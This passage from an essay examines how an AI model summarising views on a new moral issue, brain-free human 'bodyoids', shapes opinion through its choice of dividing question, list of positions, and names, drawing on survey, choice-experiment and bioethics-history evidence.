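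The researchers chose the five concepts from an initial 100, which they ranked partly by how well each one separated arguments for hunting from arguments against it. The five grouped the arguments in nearly the same way as all 100 did, so little seems to have been lost on this topic. But the ranking favours concepts that line up with the original yes-or-no question. On bodyoids, both supporters and opponents of production for profit might worry that a company would fail to check that the brain was absent. A concept for that worry would separate the two sides poorly and might be left off the list. Such a list would also be difficult to build for a new issue, because there would be no collection of 364 arguments to start from.

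### Whether the moral question has its own structure

One might object that the choice of dividing question is much less open than this suggests, because some moral questions need to be answered before others. With bodyoids, the question of what we owe the body seems to come before the question of profit. If a bodyoid is a person with the same rights as anyone else, no company may grow one for its organs, so there is no market to debate.

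This is a good argument for raising the question of moral status early, but it applies only if a bodyoid is a person. If it isn't, we still don't know whether companies should sell it, which is what the 35 and the 20 disagree about. An answer organised only around protection would put these 55 people on one side and leave out their dispute. The argument also depends on a stronger kind of protection than the 15 have in mind.

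The structure of the question rules out some ways of dividing people. Trust in Stanford would divide them, but it has little to do with what anyone owes a bodyoid. "Should companies be allowed to torture spare humans?" assumes that bodyoids can suffer, which their designers mean to prevent. The more tempting "Are you for or against bodyoids?" combines several questions, and many of the 35 could not answer it without first asking who would grow them.

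A practical decision can narrow the choice further. If a legislature is considering a bill to license bodyoid companies, an assistant explaining the bill has good reason to sort people by their views on profit. If a hospital committee is deciding what researchers may do to a bodyoid it already has, it is better to sort people by their views on protection. In both cases, the assistant can explain its choice by pointing to something outside its own answer.

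Two questions are equally defensible ways to divide the views when people can consistently combine any answer to one with any answer to the other, when both affect what we should do, and when the user has no particular decision in mind. A general request for "the different views" on bodyoids in the spring of 2025 met all three conditions. Choosing the deeper question would not have settled the matter, because people also disagree about which one is deeper. The status of the body is fundamental in Catholic World Report's argument, while someone who thinks that markets in human tissue corrupt medicine might say that the debate over status distracts from the real danger.

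An assistant can often avoid choosing between two such questions by presenting both and saying who agrees with whom on each. For bodyoids this would take a few more sentences, and the 35 could find their own view. This gets harder with more questions, since two yes-or-no questions give four combinations of answers and five give 32. People may hold far fewer combinations than logic allows. In the hunting study, the five concepts allowed 243 positions and only 35 occurred, but the researchers could find this out because they had hundreds of arguments to check.

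## Choosing how many positions to list and which ones

After settling on a question, an assistant has to decide which answers to list. Suppose the question is what the law should allow people to do with human bodyoids. Four possible answers, from strictest to loosest, are a ban, research only, research and transplants, and research, transplants, and commercial sale. An assistant might list only three of them to keep its response short.

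In a new group of 100 invented people, 40 have no view about bodyoids and take the middle option on any list they see. The other 60 divide evenly among the three options.

| Position | Support on the first list | Support on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 20 | Not listed |
| Research only | 60 | 20 |
| Transplants | 20 | 60 |
| Commercial sale | Not listed | 20 |

Nobody has made a new argument about "research only", but its support drops from a clear majority on the first list, where it looks like the sensible middle position, to a fifth of the group on the second, where it looks like the hard-line one.

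The example exaggerates a little, because it assumes the 60 divide evenly both times. If their opinions were fixed, the 20 who wanted a ban would probably choose the research-only option from the second list, since it is the strictest one left. That option would get 40, and transplants would get at least 40 from the people with no view. The research-only option would still have lost its majority and a third of its support.

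The example also assumes that people with no view will answer anyway and that they will choose the middle. The evidence is good for the first assumption but more mixed for the second.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published surveys that asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. According to HuffPost, between 20% and 40% of people in these surveys gave opinions on invented or little-known laws. In one experiment, the share with an opinion on the invented Act fell from 24% to 4% when people could say they hadn't thought much about the issue.

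Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a similar experiment with two real proposals so obscure that few people, if any, would have heard of them. The share of respondents who expressed an opinion fell from 30% to 10% or less when the question included a "no opinion" answer.

People who answer such questions seem to use whatever clue they are given rather than choose at random. When HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov asked about the invented Act again in 2013, they told some people that President Obama wanted to repeal it, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. They told others that the Republicans in Congress wanted the repeal, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

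Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that 15% of people surveyed in Britain gave an opinion on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on an "Agricultural Trade Bill", neither of which existed. Both shares are lower than in the early American surveys, possibly because the British question had a middle answer, "neither support nor oppose", which between a fifth and a quarter of people chose. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the fictitious bills.

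A reader who has just heard of bodyoids knows more than these respondents did, because bodyoids are a real proposal. But the reader may still have no view, and may rely mainly on the assistant's list to judge what a reasonable view would be.

### Why the middle gains support

Many people who choose a middle answer have no opinion. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people in Britain about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Each question had five answers, with "neither" in the middle. When someone chose "neither", the interviewer asked whether they had an opinion in the middle or no opinion at all. Depending on the question, between 69% and 84% said they had none. The researchers think many of them were embarrassed to say "don't know". One reason for thinking so is that people who claimed an interest in the subject were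 more likely to choose "neither" when they had no opinion. In a second survey, printing "don't know" on the answer card did not make people less likely to choose "neither".

The middle answers in Schuman and Presser's experiments, published in full in 1981, are closer to "research only" than "neither" is, because they were real policies, such as keeping the marijuana laws as they were. Kalton and Schuman report that offering a middle answer raised the share of people choosing it by 10% to 20% in these experiments and by 15% to 49% in another series. "Don't know" answers fell by only about 2% on average in Schuman and Presser's experiments, which could have been chance, so most of the people who moved to the middle answer would otherwise have picked a side.

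This doesn't mean they had firm views, since the experiments with invented laws show that people will pick a side even without a firm view. But it does make the 40 in the example less realistic. A real policy in the middle of a list probably attracts some people with no view and many with a weak one.

Experiments on shopping suggest why weak preferences shift. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products described by two features. Different groups saw different sets, so a product could be in the middle for one group and at the end for another. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair got 26% of the choices when it was at the end of the set and 48% when it was between a simpler, more reliable model and a fancier, less reliable one. The advantage of being in the middle, called the *compromise effect*, averaged 17.5 percentage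 points across 11 such comparisons and was statistically significant in nine.

According to Simonson, people who don't know which feature matters more tend to choose the middle option because it is the easiest to justify. If so, this tendency should be stronger when they expect to defend their choice. It was stronger in a pilot study with 147 students, but there was almost no difference in the larger study.

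An option can shift opinion even when nobody can choose it. Some of the students chose between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in worse condition, and half chose the nearer one. Other students also read about a shabbier apartment only a mile away, which was no longer available. That put the apartment 6 miles away in the middle, and 66% chose it. Similarly, if an assistant lists commercial sale for completeness, without expecting any reader to support it, that might make transplants look more moderate.

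Later research supports the compromise effect but qualifies it. *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) treats it as something economists need to correct for when they infer people's attitudes to risk from their choices. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice* (Chernev, 2004) found that whether an option looks extreme also depends on how balanced its own features are, so the middle option does not always look like a compromise.

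None of these experiments involved moral positions, and shoppers give up less by compromising than people with moral convictions do. Someone who believes that a bodyoid is a person will not accept research on it just because a list puts research in the middle. The effect is probably strongest among people who see merit in both sides, and a new issue is likely to have many of them. The experiments also made people choose, whereas someone reading an assistant's answer may not choose anything.

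An assistant could list an even number of positions so that no single one is in the middle. If it listed all four, the 60 people with a view would divide into groups of 15. If the 40 with no view then split evenly between the two inner options, research only and transplants would get 35 each, and a ban and commercial sale 15 each. But leaving out a middle position just to get an even number would be unfair to people who actually hold it. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic found in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* that offering a middle answer made measurements of attitudes to science more reliable and no less valid.

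### Splitting and merging positions

The economist Nicolaus Tideman opened a 1987 paper on voting with a story from when he was 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, and he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Most of Charlotte's supporters would presumably have voted for Michelle if Charlotte had not run.

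Tideman called a group of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks anyone else between them. When each person votes for only one candidate, clones split their support. He argued that a good voting rule should not let a candidate win or lose because someone has added a clone of another candidate.

Similar positions can divide support in the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour research only and 40 favour a ban. An assistant might split the research-only position into three: research by universities, research by licensed companies, and research by anyone who can prove that the brain is absent. If the 60 divide evenly among these, each gets 20 and the ban becomes the most popular position on the list.

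But splitting can also make a position look larger. Someone who reads the same answer without choosing from it sees three positions in favour of research and one against. If each gets a paragraph, research takes up three quarters of the answer, and the reader might think that hardly anyone wants a ban. A pollster who asked people to choose from the same list would find the ban ahead. So whether splitting helps or hurts research depends on whether people count the positions or choose among them.

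Merging positions creates a different problem because it can hide disagreements. If an assistant combined research, transplants and commercial sale into "allow bodyoids", the label would be accurate but incomplete. It would group people who accept research but are horrified by the sale of bodies with people who want to sell them.

Tideman's definition suggests merging two positions if they are clones and otherwise listing them separately. To apply this rule, the assistant would need to know how people rank the positions. For example, a person who distrusts companies might rank university research first, transplants in public hospitals second and company research last. Because that person ranks another position between the two kinds of research, they are not clones, even though they look like versions of one view. Surveys might show whether many people think this way about an old issue. The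 assistant has to guess when the issue is new, and the PERSPECTRA results suggest that models tend to count too many distinct opinions.

Adding a weak version of a position may also help the stronger version. In Simonson's study, 31% of people chose a beer that cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65 over a better, more expensive one. When the list also included a beer with the same rating that cost $2.20, 43% chose the $1.90 beer, because the added beer gave them a reason to like it. In the same way, adding "companies may sell bodyoids without checking for a brain" to a list might make "companies may sell bodyoids if they check" look careful.

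This *attraction effect* is a weaker basis for predictions about moral positions than the compromise effect. *The Limits of Attraction* reports that nearly all the evidence for it comes from highly simplified options, such as televisions described only by a price and a quality score, and counts only five studies that found it with more natural options. An assistant describes positions in sentences, which makes it less obvious that one position is a worse version of another.

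### Positions that are not on the list

In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five answers, and others answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the free answers were not among the five. For example, 17% of people talked about satisfaction or liking the job, and about 15% wanted pleasant or enjoyable work. But when people had the card, only 1% gave an answer that was not on it.

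The card also made some answers look more popular. Of the people who saw it, 17.2% chose "Chances for advancement", but only 1.8% of people answering in their own words mentioned promotion. Anyone who saw only the card's results would have thought its five answers covered almost everyone.

The free answers were not necessarily more accurate. Someone who says "satisfaction" may mean what the card called a feeling of accomplishment, and Schuman and Presser had some indirect evidence that a well-made list can classify people better than their own words do. But when they rewrote this list using the free answers from the first experiment, the new version still covered only 58% of what people said without a list.

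An assistant might list three positions on bodyoids: ban them, allow them only for research, or allow them for transplants. A reader who wants to delay all work until scientists can prove that the bodies feel nothing may decide that "research only" is close enough, or that their own idea must be naive because nobody else seems to hold it. This position has no campaign group to complain about its omission, and the reader is unlikely to write to OpenAI, so a company that judged its answers by complaints would conclude that this one was fine.

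An assistant can't list every position, and leaving one out does little harm when a listed position is close to it. Someone who wants research with a five-year licence loses little if the list says only "research". But someone who wants a delay disagrees with every option on the list, because the ban is permanent and the other two options allow work to begin now.

### How a committee's option became the 14-day rule

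A position that hardly anyone held at first sometimes ends up on everyone's list. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, governments had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos in the laboratory. Some people thought an embryo deserved the same protection as a child, and others thought it was a cluster of cells.

In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, concluded that research on embryos could be acceptable under certain conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, by which time an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting. The government did not adopt the board's recommendations, and the board closed in 1980.

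A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, mainly for a different reason. At about 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins. The committee had other options, including 17 days, which the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested because the nervous system begins to form around then. The committee acknowledged that there was no single biologically correct stage at which to stop, but said a precise limit was needed to calm public anxiety. Three of its 16 members opposed all embryo research.

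In February 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. The government eventually brought in its own bill, which made the committee's compromise one of two sides by offering Parliament a clause that banned research and an alternative that allowed it for up to 14 days. The Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193 in April 1990, and the limit became law that year.

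The choice of options can't explain the whole change between 1985 and 1990, because scientists and patients campaigned hard for research in those years. But the campaigners had a specific limit to defend, and members who disliked unlimited research could vote for that limit instead.

Other countries, including Canada and Australia, later put the same limit into law, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research adopted it in its guidelines. For decades the limit barely restricted research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams reported that they had kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and had stopped because of the rule.

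In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It called for public discussion and said that specialist committees could consider proposals where the public broadly supported such research and the law allowed it, but it did not endorse the research. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in late 2024. Supporters of the 28-day limit argue that scientists can study later stages using tissue from abortions, so days 14 to 28 are the hardest to study.

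The argument is now largely about whether the limit should be 14 or 28 days. Other views fit less easily into it, such as the view that scientists may use embryos left over from fertility treatment for as long as they like but must never create any for research. Adding 28 days also affects which position looks like the compromise, which is 14 days if the list is a ban, 14 days and 28 days, but 28 days if the list is 14 days, 28 days and no limit. The shopping experiments suggest that the choice of list could affect people with weak views, though nobody seems to have tested this on the embryo question.

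### When inventing a position is useful

One could reply that the Warnock committee did what a new issue needs. People who disagreed about what an embryo is could still agree on a rule, and inspectors could enforce it because they only had to count days. If the committee had only described the opinions it found, Parliament might have had to choose between a ban and no limit, and in 1985 it was ready to choose a ban. Opponents of all embryo research will not think this was a good result, but even they could see what the rule allowed and argue against it.

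It would be a mistake to tell assistants never to suggest a position that nobody holds yet. A user who asks how a hospital might handle bodyoids could benefit from a suggestion to allow research only after two independent laboratories have confirmed that the brain is absent. That rule might even suit people who otherwise disagree.

But the Warnock committee made its proposal openly. Its members were named, and it took evidence from outside groups, gave its reasons for choosing 14 days, and printed the objections of members who disagreed. Parliament then argued about the proposal for six years. If an assistant makes up a position and writes "others favour research after two independent checks", the reader can't tell that nobody has defended the idea or looked for problems with it. The assistant could fix this by saying the idea is its own.

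It would still be hard to know whether people liked the suggestion or only its place on the list. In Gwern's survey, the 48% who would let surgeons take organs from babies with anencephaly "only after natural death" chose the middle answer. They may have believed it, since it resembles the usual rule for organ donors, or some may have chosen it because it sounded moderate. A researcher could test this as Simonson did with calculators, by showing the same answer in the middle of a list to one group and at the end to another. If the answer kept most of its 48% at the end, its place on the list would not explain its popularity.

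## Naming the issue, the positions and the people who hold them

An assistant that has decided which positions to list on a new issue still has to name each one, for example "the precautionary view". It may also need names for the thing at issue, such as "bodyoid" or "spare body", and for the people who hold each position, such as "bodyoid sceptics".

The name of the thing at issue can imply what it is and how people may treat it. The name of a position can suggest that the people who hold it are reasonable or extreme. A noun for those people can make strangers who happen to agree sound like members of a group.

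### What the names for bodyoids assume

The ending "-oid" means "resembling", so "bodyoid" suggests something like a body but not quite one. Yet Charlesworth and colleagues define bodyoids as bodies. Catholic World Report's argument starts from the claim that a bodyoid is a living human body, which may sound odd to someone who learned the word first. "Spare" suggests a part kept for somebody else's use. Charlesworth and colleagues conceded that describing human bodies in "such commodifying terms" may be disturbing, but replied that medicine depends on human biological materials as a commodity anyway.

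R3 Bio's term "organ sack" makes the body sound like a container, which may not help the company. *Weekly reads* (2026), on the stem-cell blog The Niche, saw "a definite gross factor" in such terms, and Vice's *Why This Startup Wants to Make Brainless Human Clones* compared "organ sacks" to street slang from a cyberpunk novel. Kheriaty complained in The Free Press that "bodyoid" was an "infelicitous term", but the article's headline called the bodies zombies, which is hardly more helpful to a reader deciding whether anyone should make them.

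Even a small change in wording can matter. "Brainless" suggests that the body lacks something it should have, while "brain-free", the word The Jerusalem Post used, suggests that somebody left out something unwanted. R3 Bio's co-founder Alice Gilman takes the second view and says of the organ sack that "it's not missing anything". A large part of the disagreement is about whether a human body without a brain is missing something.

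### How a presidential council named cloning

The US President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, tried to solve a similar problem in public. Scientists can clone a mammal by removing an egg's nucleus and replacing it with the nucleus of a body cell, a technique called somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT). If the egg starts dividing, they can take stem cells from it a few days later, or they can transfer it to a uterus, as they did to produce Dolly the sheep. People usually called the first use "therapeutic cloning" and the second "reproductive cloning".

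By late 2001, people were already arguing over what to call cloned human embryos. National Journal's *The Language of Biotech* (2001) reported that Ronald Green, ethics adviser to a company that said it had cloned human embryos, preferred "cleaved eggs" because the word "embryo" made the public picture "a little baby walking around". Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee called it unscientific to think that a thing's nature depends on people's attitude to it.

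In the terminology chapter of *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics distinguished what an act is from how and why people do it. The Council rejected "therapeutic cloning" because the act itself heals nobody, any treatments were still hypothetical, and the research destroys the embryo. It rejected "reproductive cloning" as the name for only one use because some people argue that all cloning reproduces a human being at its earliest stage. It also rejected "research cloning", which might have implied that scientists were merely curious. It chose "cloning-for-biomedical-research" and "cloning-to-produce-children" instead.

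The Council also rejected SCNT as a name for the act, because the term describes a technique and leaves out the result. In a footnote, it compared this to calling walking "sequential alternate leg advancement". For the result, it chose "cloned human embryo" over terms such as "activated cell" and "clump of cells", mainly because the entity could presumably develop as an ordinary embryo does. It did not want to coin a word because relevant ones already existed and a new one might confuse people.

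The Council also gave a moral reason: a name should not define away the question of whether destroying the thing is wrong. That is a sensible precaution against treating a human being as material, but it gives less weight to the opposite mistake of abandoning useful research because a word made some cells sound like a baby. The Council knew that "embryo" had this effect on some people and admitted that none of its terms was "entirely trouble-free".

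### Objections to the Council's choices

Some of the sharpest criticism of the President's Council on Bioethics came from its own members. According to the Council's transcript *Human Cloning 4* (2002), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga said in February 2002 that "embryo" was "flat out wrong" for a clone, since biologists used the word for what grows from a fertilised egg. He preferred "synthesizing a totipotent cell", meaning one that can grow into a whole organism. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo answered that the definition left out clones only because nobody had needed it to cover them before. The same reply applies to bodyoids, living human bodies designed never to have a mind. People settled the ordinary meanings of "body", "person" and "corpse" before anyone had proposed bodyoids, so an assistant can't use a dictionary to decide which word fits.

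Stephen Carter, a law professor, suggested avoiding descriptive adjectives and calling the two uses of cloning "Type 1" and "Type 2". Charles Krauthammer suspected that these names "simply would not take" and offered "nonreproductive" for the research use. Another member recalled an earlier objection to that word, that all cloning is reproductive. Gilbert Meilaender liked Carter's placeholders but pointed out that the members would still have to define them, and they could not agree on the definition. Carter's own draft definition used the word "embryo".

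Quotation marks didn't help either. Some members thought putting them around "therapeutic" implied the word was wrong, while others thought leaving them off implied it was right.

In a personal statement appended to the report of the President's Council on Bioethics, Gazzaniga still called "cloning-for-biomedical-research" a bit of a misnomer. He suggested "lifesaving cloning", which is much more obviously slanted.

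Leon Kass, the chairman, argued that calling the thing an embryo did not settle what anyone may do with it. The final vote gives him some support. All 17 members opposed cloning to produce children, but on cloning for research, ten backed a four-year moratorium and seven would have allowed it with regulation. These members had argued about the words for months, and they still disagreed about what to allow while using the same vocabulary. The same may not hold for a reader who meets the word "embryo" in one paragraph of an assistant's answer, without having had that argument.

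Few people outside the Council seem to have adopted its names for the two uses. Russo, in *US council*, used the terms "reproductive" and "therapeutic" cloning to report its recommendations. Fifteen years later, *The global governance of human cloning* still described those terms as common though not scientifically accurate.

The chapter also did not end the dispute among scientists. Progress Educational Trust's *War of the words* describes how Irving Weissman of Stanford defended the phrase "nuclear transplantation to produce human pluripotent stem cell lines" and wrongly claimed that the Council had called the cloning label inaccurate. Kass objected to "artful redefinition", and Stanford apologised for the misquotation.

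### Whether changing a name changes opinions

Kathy Hudson and her colleagues at the Genetics and Public Policy Center tested one of these names on more than 2,000 Americans. Half answered questions about "cloning" and half answered the same questions with "SCNT" in its place, according to New Scientist's *Biologists want to drop the word 'cloning'* (2006).

| Use | Approval when called "cloning" | Approval when called "SCNT" |
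|---|---|---|
| Deriving stem cells from embryos | 29% | 46% |
| Creating babies | 10% | 24% |

With about 1,000 people in each half, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The biologists who favoured "SCNT" wanted the name to separate stem-cell research from making babies, but it mostly raised approval of both and barely widened the gap between them. Approval of the research was 19 points higher than approval of making babies under the old name and 22 points higher under the new one.

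One explanation is that "cloning" frightens people. Another is that many people did not know what SCNT was and approved of it because it sounded medical. The magazine reports only the approval figures from a conference talk, so it is hard to tell how many people moved from opposition and how many from being unsure. The effect may also be smaller for bodyoids, because "cloning" was already notorious and few people have strong feelings about "bodyoid".

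Results for a more familiar issue are mixed. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, found that 44% of Republicans believed in the phenomenon when the question called it "global warming" and 60% when it was called "climate change". Democrats' answers were almost identical. The description of temperatures also changed slightly, from "going up" to "changing", which is an easier claim to accept. Gallup compared the two names in 2014, using different questions from the 2011 study, and found that Americans reacted to them in much the same way. A new name probably matters most when people know little else about the issue, but these studies do not test that directly.

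### When there is no neutral word

An instruction to use neutral terms works if people already have a word that most sides tolerate. But in the spring of 2025, almost the only name for bodyoids came from the three people proposing them. Later names came from a company seeking investors and from critics and journalists.

An accurate term can still be slanted, because people can choose it for its associations. In October 2001 the cancer researcher Bert Vogelstein urged senators to replace "therapeutic cloning" with "somatic cell nuclear transfer". Five weeks later, according to National Journal, he had switched to "nuclear transplantation". He called that term perfectly accurate and also praised its connotation of bone marrow and heart transplants. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, suggested that journalists let each faction use its own term, though she thought no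 wording could be free of slant. Her suggestion works only when factions exist, and a new issue may involve no one yet except an inventor.

An existing technical term is attractive when the popular one is plainly wrong. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) reports that many researchers dislike the name "mini-brains" for brain organoids, and some prefer "neural organoids". Greely objects to calling them brains because they are too small and lack a brain's architecture. But a technical term can hide what people care about. First Things' *More Political Scientist Word Games* (2006) accused supporters of a Missouri ballot measure of claiming to ban human cloning while legalising it under the name SCNT. A technical term may also cause readers to stop paying attention, as one reader warned in The Scientist's *A Stem Cell Makeover*.

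A newly coined term avoids old associations, but nobody else uses it, so a reader can't look it up or easily find what critics have written. Coining one also gives the assistant power to shape the issue, which a neutral term was supposed to prevent.

Giving both names works for "assisted dying" and "assisted suicide" because a large group of people uses each one. Writing "bodyoids, or zombies" would pair a proposer's term with an insult, and it would imply that there are two sides when the second name might come from a single headline.

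A long description seems the best place to start. An assistant could write "a living human body grown from stem cells and altered so that it never develops a brain, which its proposers call a bodyoid". Someone could still object to "living" or "human", but they would be objecting to an explicit claim. The description is too long to repeat in every sentence, so the assistant will soon go back to "bodyoid", and by the fifth use a reader may have forgotten whose word it was. Introducing the word this way still seems better than using it without ever saying whose it is.

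### Names for positions and for people

Loaded names for positions are easier to avoid, because an assistant can usually state what each position would allow. "Precautionary" could apply to a ban, to allowing only research, or to a delay until scientists can show that the bodies feel nothing. A supporter of transplants might say the real precaution is to make sure patients don't die waiting for organs. If only one position gets the name, the others look careless. "No work until scientists can show that the bodies feel nothing" is longer, but supporters and opponents could both agree that it states the view correctly.

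Once such names are established, they can be hard to put aside. Carter told the President's Council on Bioethics about a Yale Law School committee that was discussing an internal procedure when somebody used abortion as an analogy. The members began arguing over "pro-choice" and "pro-life" and could not get back to their subject.

Using one noun for a set of people implies that they belong together. National Journal reported that supporters of cloning research often described their critics as religious, pro-life advocates, although the critics included environmentalists and supporters of abortion rights. An assistant could make the same mistake with the 100 invented people by calling everyone who objects to commercial production a "bodyoid opponent", including the 35, many of whom might be happy for a public hospital to grow a bodyoid.

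Some evidence suggests that describing a person with a noun makes a trait seem more permanent. In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999), Gelman and Heyman told young children about people with unusual habits. Children thought a girl's habit was more likely to last if they heard that she was "a carrot-eater" than if they heard that she ate carrots whenever she could.

Whether a noun changes what adults do is much less clear. Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011), in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, asked some Americans about being "a voter" and others about voting, and found turnout 11 to 14 percentage points higher with the noun. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison in a much larger field experiment and found a difference of about zero. Bryan's group replied that the later study used low-profile primaries, where being a voter might mean less to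 people. Even if they are right, the effect may not extend to a new label such as "bodyoid sceptic", because "voter" is an identity most adults already understand and many admire.

A single noun in an assistant's answer can give readers the wrong idea of who agrees with whom, even if it probably won't make anyone join a side. The assistant can easily avoid this by writing "people who would ban commercial production" instead.

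## How described positions become camps

Suppose several AI assistants, when asked about bodyoids, mention a group who think such a body is not a person but object to a market in it. Some of the 35 invented people who hold this view recognise it as their own and learn that others share it. A few of them say so in public, including a well-known nurse and a union official. Other people notice and begin to treat it as the view of nurses and trade unionists. Someone then argues for the companies partly because they dislike unions, and by now the 35 may be turning into a camp.

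Schattschneider and Riker wrote mostly about politicians who divided people on purpose, but described positions can become camps without anyone intending it. The process can also stop early. Readers may forget the answer by the next day, or the people who speak up may have so little in common that nobody can tell what kind of person holds the view.

### Ten parallel worlds

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that a few early supporters can affect who ends up on which side. The researchers recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two online experiments and asked whether they agreed with statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and the use of genetic information. They had tested the statements beforehand and chosen ones on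 which people had few existing opinions.

In each experiment, the researchers assigned people at random to ten separate groups, or "worlds". No participant knew that other worlds existed. In eight worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the two were equal. Each answer updated what the next person in that world saw. In the other two worlds, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

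The first experiment, which had 2,271 participants and 20 statements, suggests that a statement's content often did not decide which party liked it, because the party that liked it changed between worlds. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in at least one world and less likely in at least one other. In one world, a majority of Democrats supported a statement about students' character while Republicans opposed it, and in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. Between any two of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

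Democrats and Republicans also disagreed more when they could see each other's answers. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap was about 10 percentage points in the two worlds without influence and 29 points in the other eight. In one world, Republican majorities supported the statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, and Democratic majorities supported the ones about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. Someone who knew only that world could probably have thought of a reason those views belong together.

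Macy and colleagues then checked what best predicted how a statement would divide the parties in a given world. The gap among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The gap in the worlds without influence had a correlation of only 0.18. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.43 for what seems to be the same comparison, which is still well below 0.67.)

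### Why a few people can matter so much

In a simplified version of the experiment, people answer in pairs, one Republican and one Democrat. As long as the two people in each pair give the same answer, the parties stay equal and the statement stays purple. The first time only one of them agrees with the statement, it turns the colour of that person's party. From then on, suppose that 60% of each party answer according to its colour, so that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a blue statement.

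Later pairs can turn the statement purple again, but this becomes less likely as more people follow the colour. The parties end up about 20 points apart, even if they would have answered identically without influence. The 60% is invented, but in the first experiment 62% of answers matched the participant's own party when people could see earlier answers.

The content of the statement still matters in this model, because it affects which party is likely to be first to agree.

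| Would agree without influence | Only the Republican in a pair agrees | Only the Democrat agrees | Both answer alike | Chance that Republicans end up as the supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of Republicans, 50% of Democrats | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% of Republicans, 45% of Democrats | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% of Republicans, 30% of Democrats | 49% | 9% | 42% | 84% |

The last column is the chance that only the Republican agrees, divided by the chance that the two disagree with each other. Luck matters a lot when the parties differ by ten points, and much less when they differ by 40. It therefore matters how far people already lean when they first hear about an issue. Many religious conservatives probably lean strongly on whether a bodyoid deserves protection, because of their views on embryos. Fewer people may lean strongly on whether a company or a public hospital should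 grow one, so early supporters could have more effect on that question.

### What the experiment leaves open

The second experiment, with 2,310 people, suggested a smaller role for early supporters. Macy and colleagues turned the survey into a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree with each statement. Participants who could see earlier answers also had to choose an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. The parties still divided in unpredictable ways, but this time later answers correlated more strongly with the party gap measured without influence (0.69) than with the first ten people's answers (0.42).

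The researchers had expected the game to strengthen social influence. They think it weakened that influence because the extra tasks made people consider what the statement said and why a party might like it. They conclude that alignments become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than a statement's own appeal. If they are right, alignments may depend less on chance when an assistant asks readers to think about the reasons for each position than when it lists who supports what.

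Other features of the design probably made influence stronger than it would be in ordinary life. Every question began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", and the colours showed which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one person looked the same as a lead of fifty. The researchers defend the colours by arguing that people usually know which party backs a policy but not by what margin. But participants could not talk to each other and saw no news reports or campaigns, all of which might make influence stronger outside the laboratory. There seems to be no direct replication.

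For a new moral issue, the experiment's largest gap is that everyone in all ten worlds read the same statements. The experiment varied who appeared to support a position, but not how the positions were described or which ones were listed. It also used two existing parties, so it can explain how an issue becomes attached to Democrats and Republicans, but it doesn't show how 35 strangers with no party of their own become a group.

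### Dividing people with a balanced description

Research on nanotechnology, the making of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, comes closer to testing the effect of a description. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, when more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Everyone read a short definition. About 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

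The researchers had also measured people's general outlook on society. *Hierarchical individualists* are comfortable with differences in rank and want people to look after themselves. *Egalitarian communitarians* want more equality and think society should look after its members. In the table, a higher number means a more favourable view of nanotechnology.

| Outlook | Read only the definition | Also read about benefits and risks |
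|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
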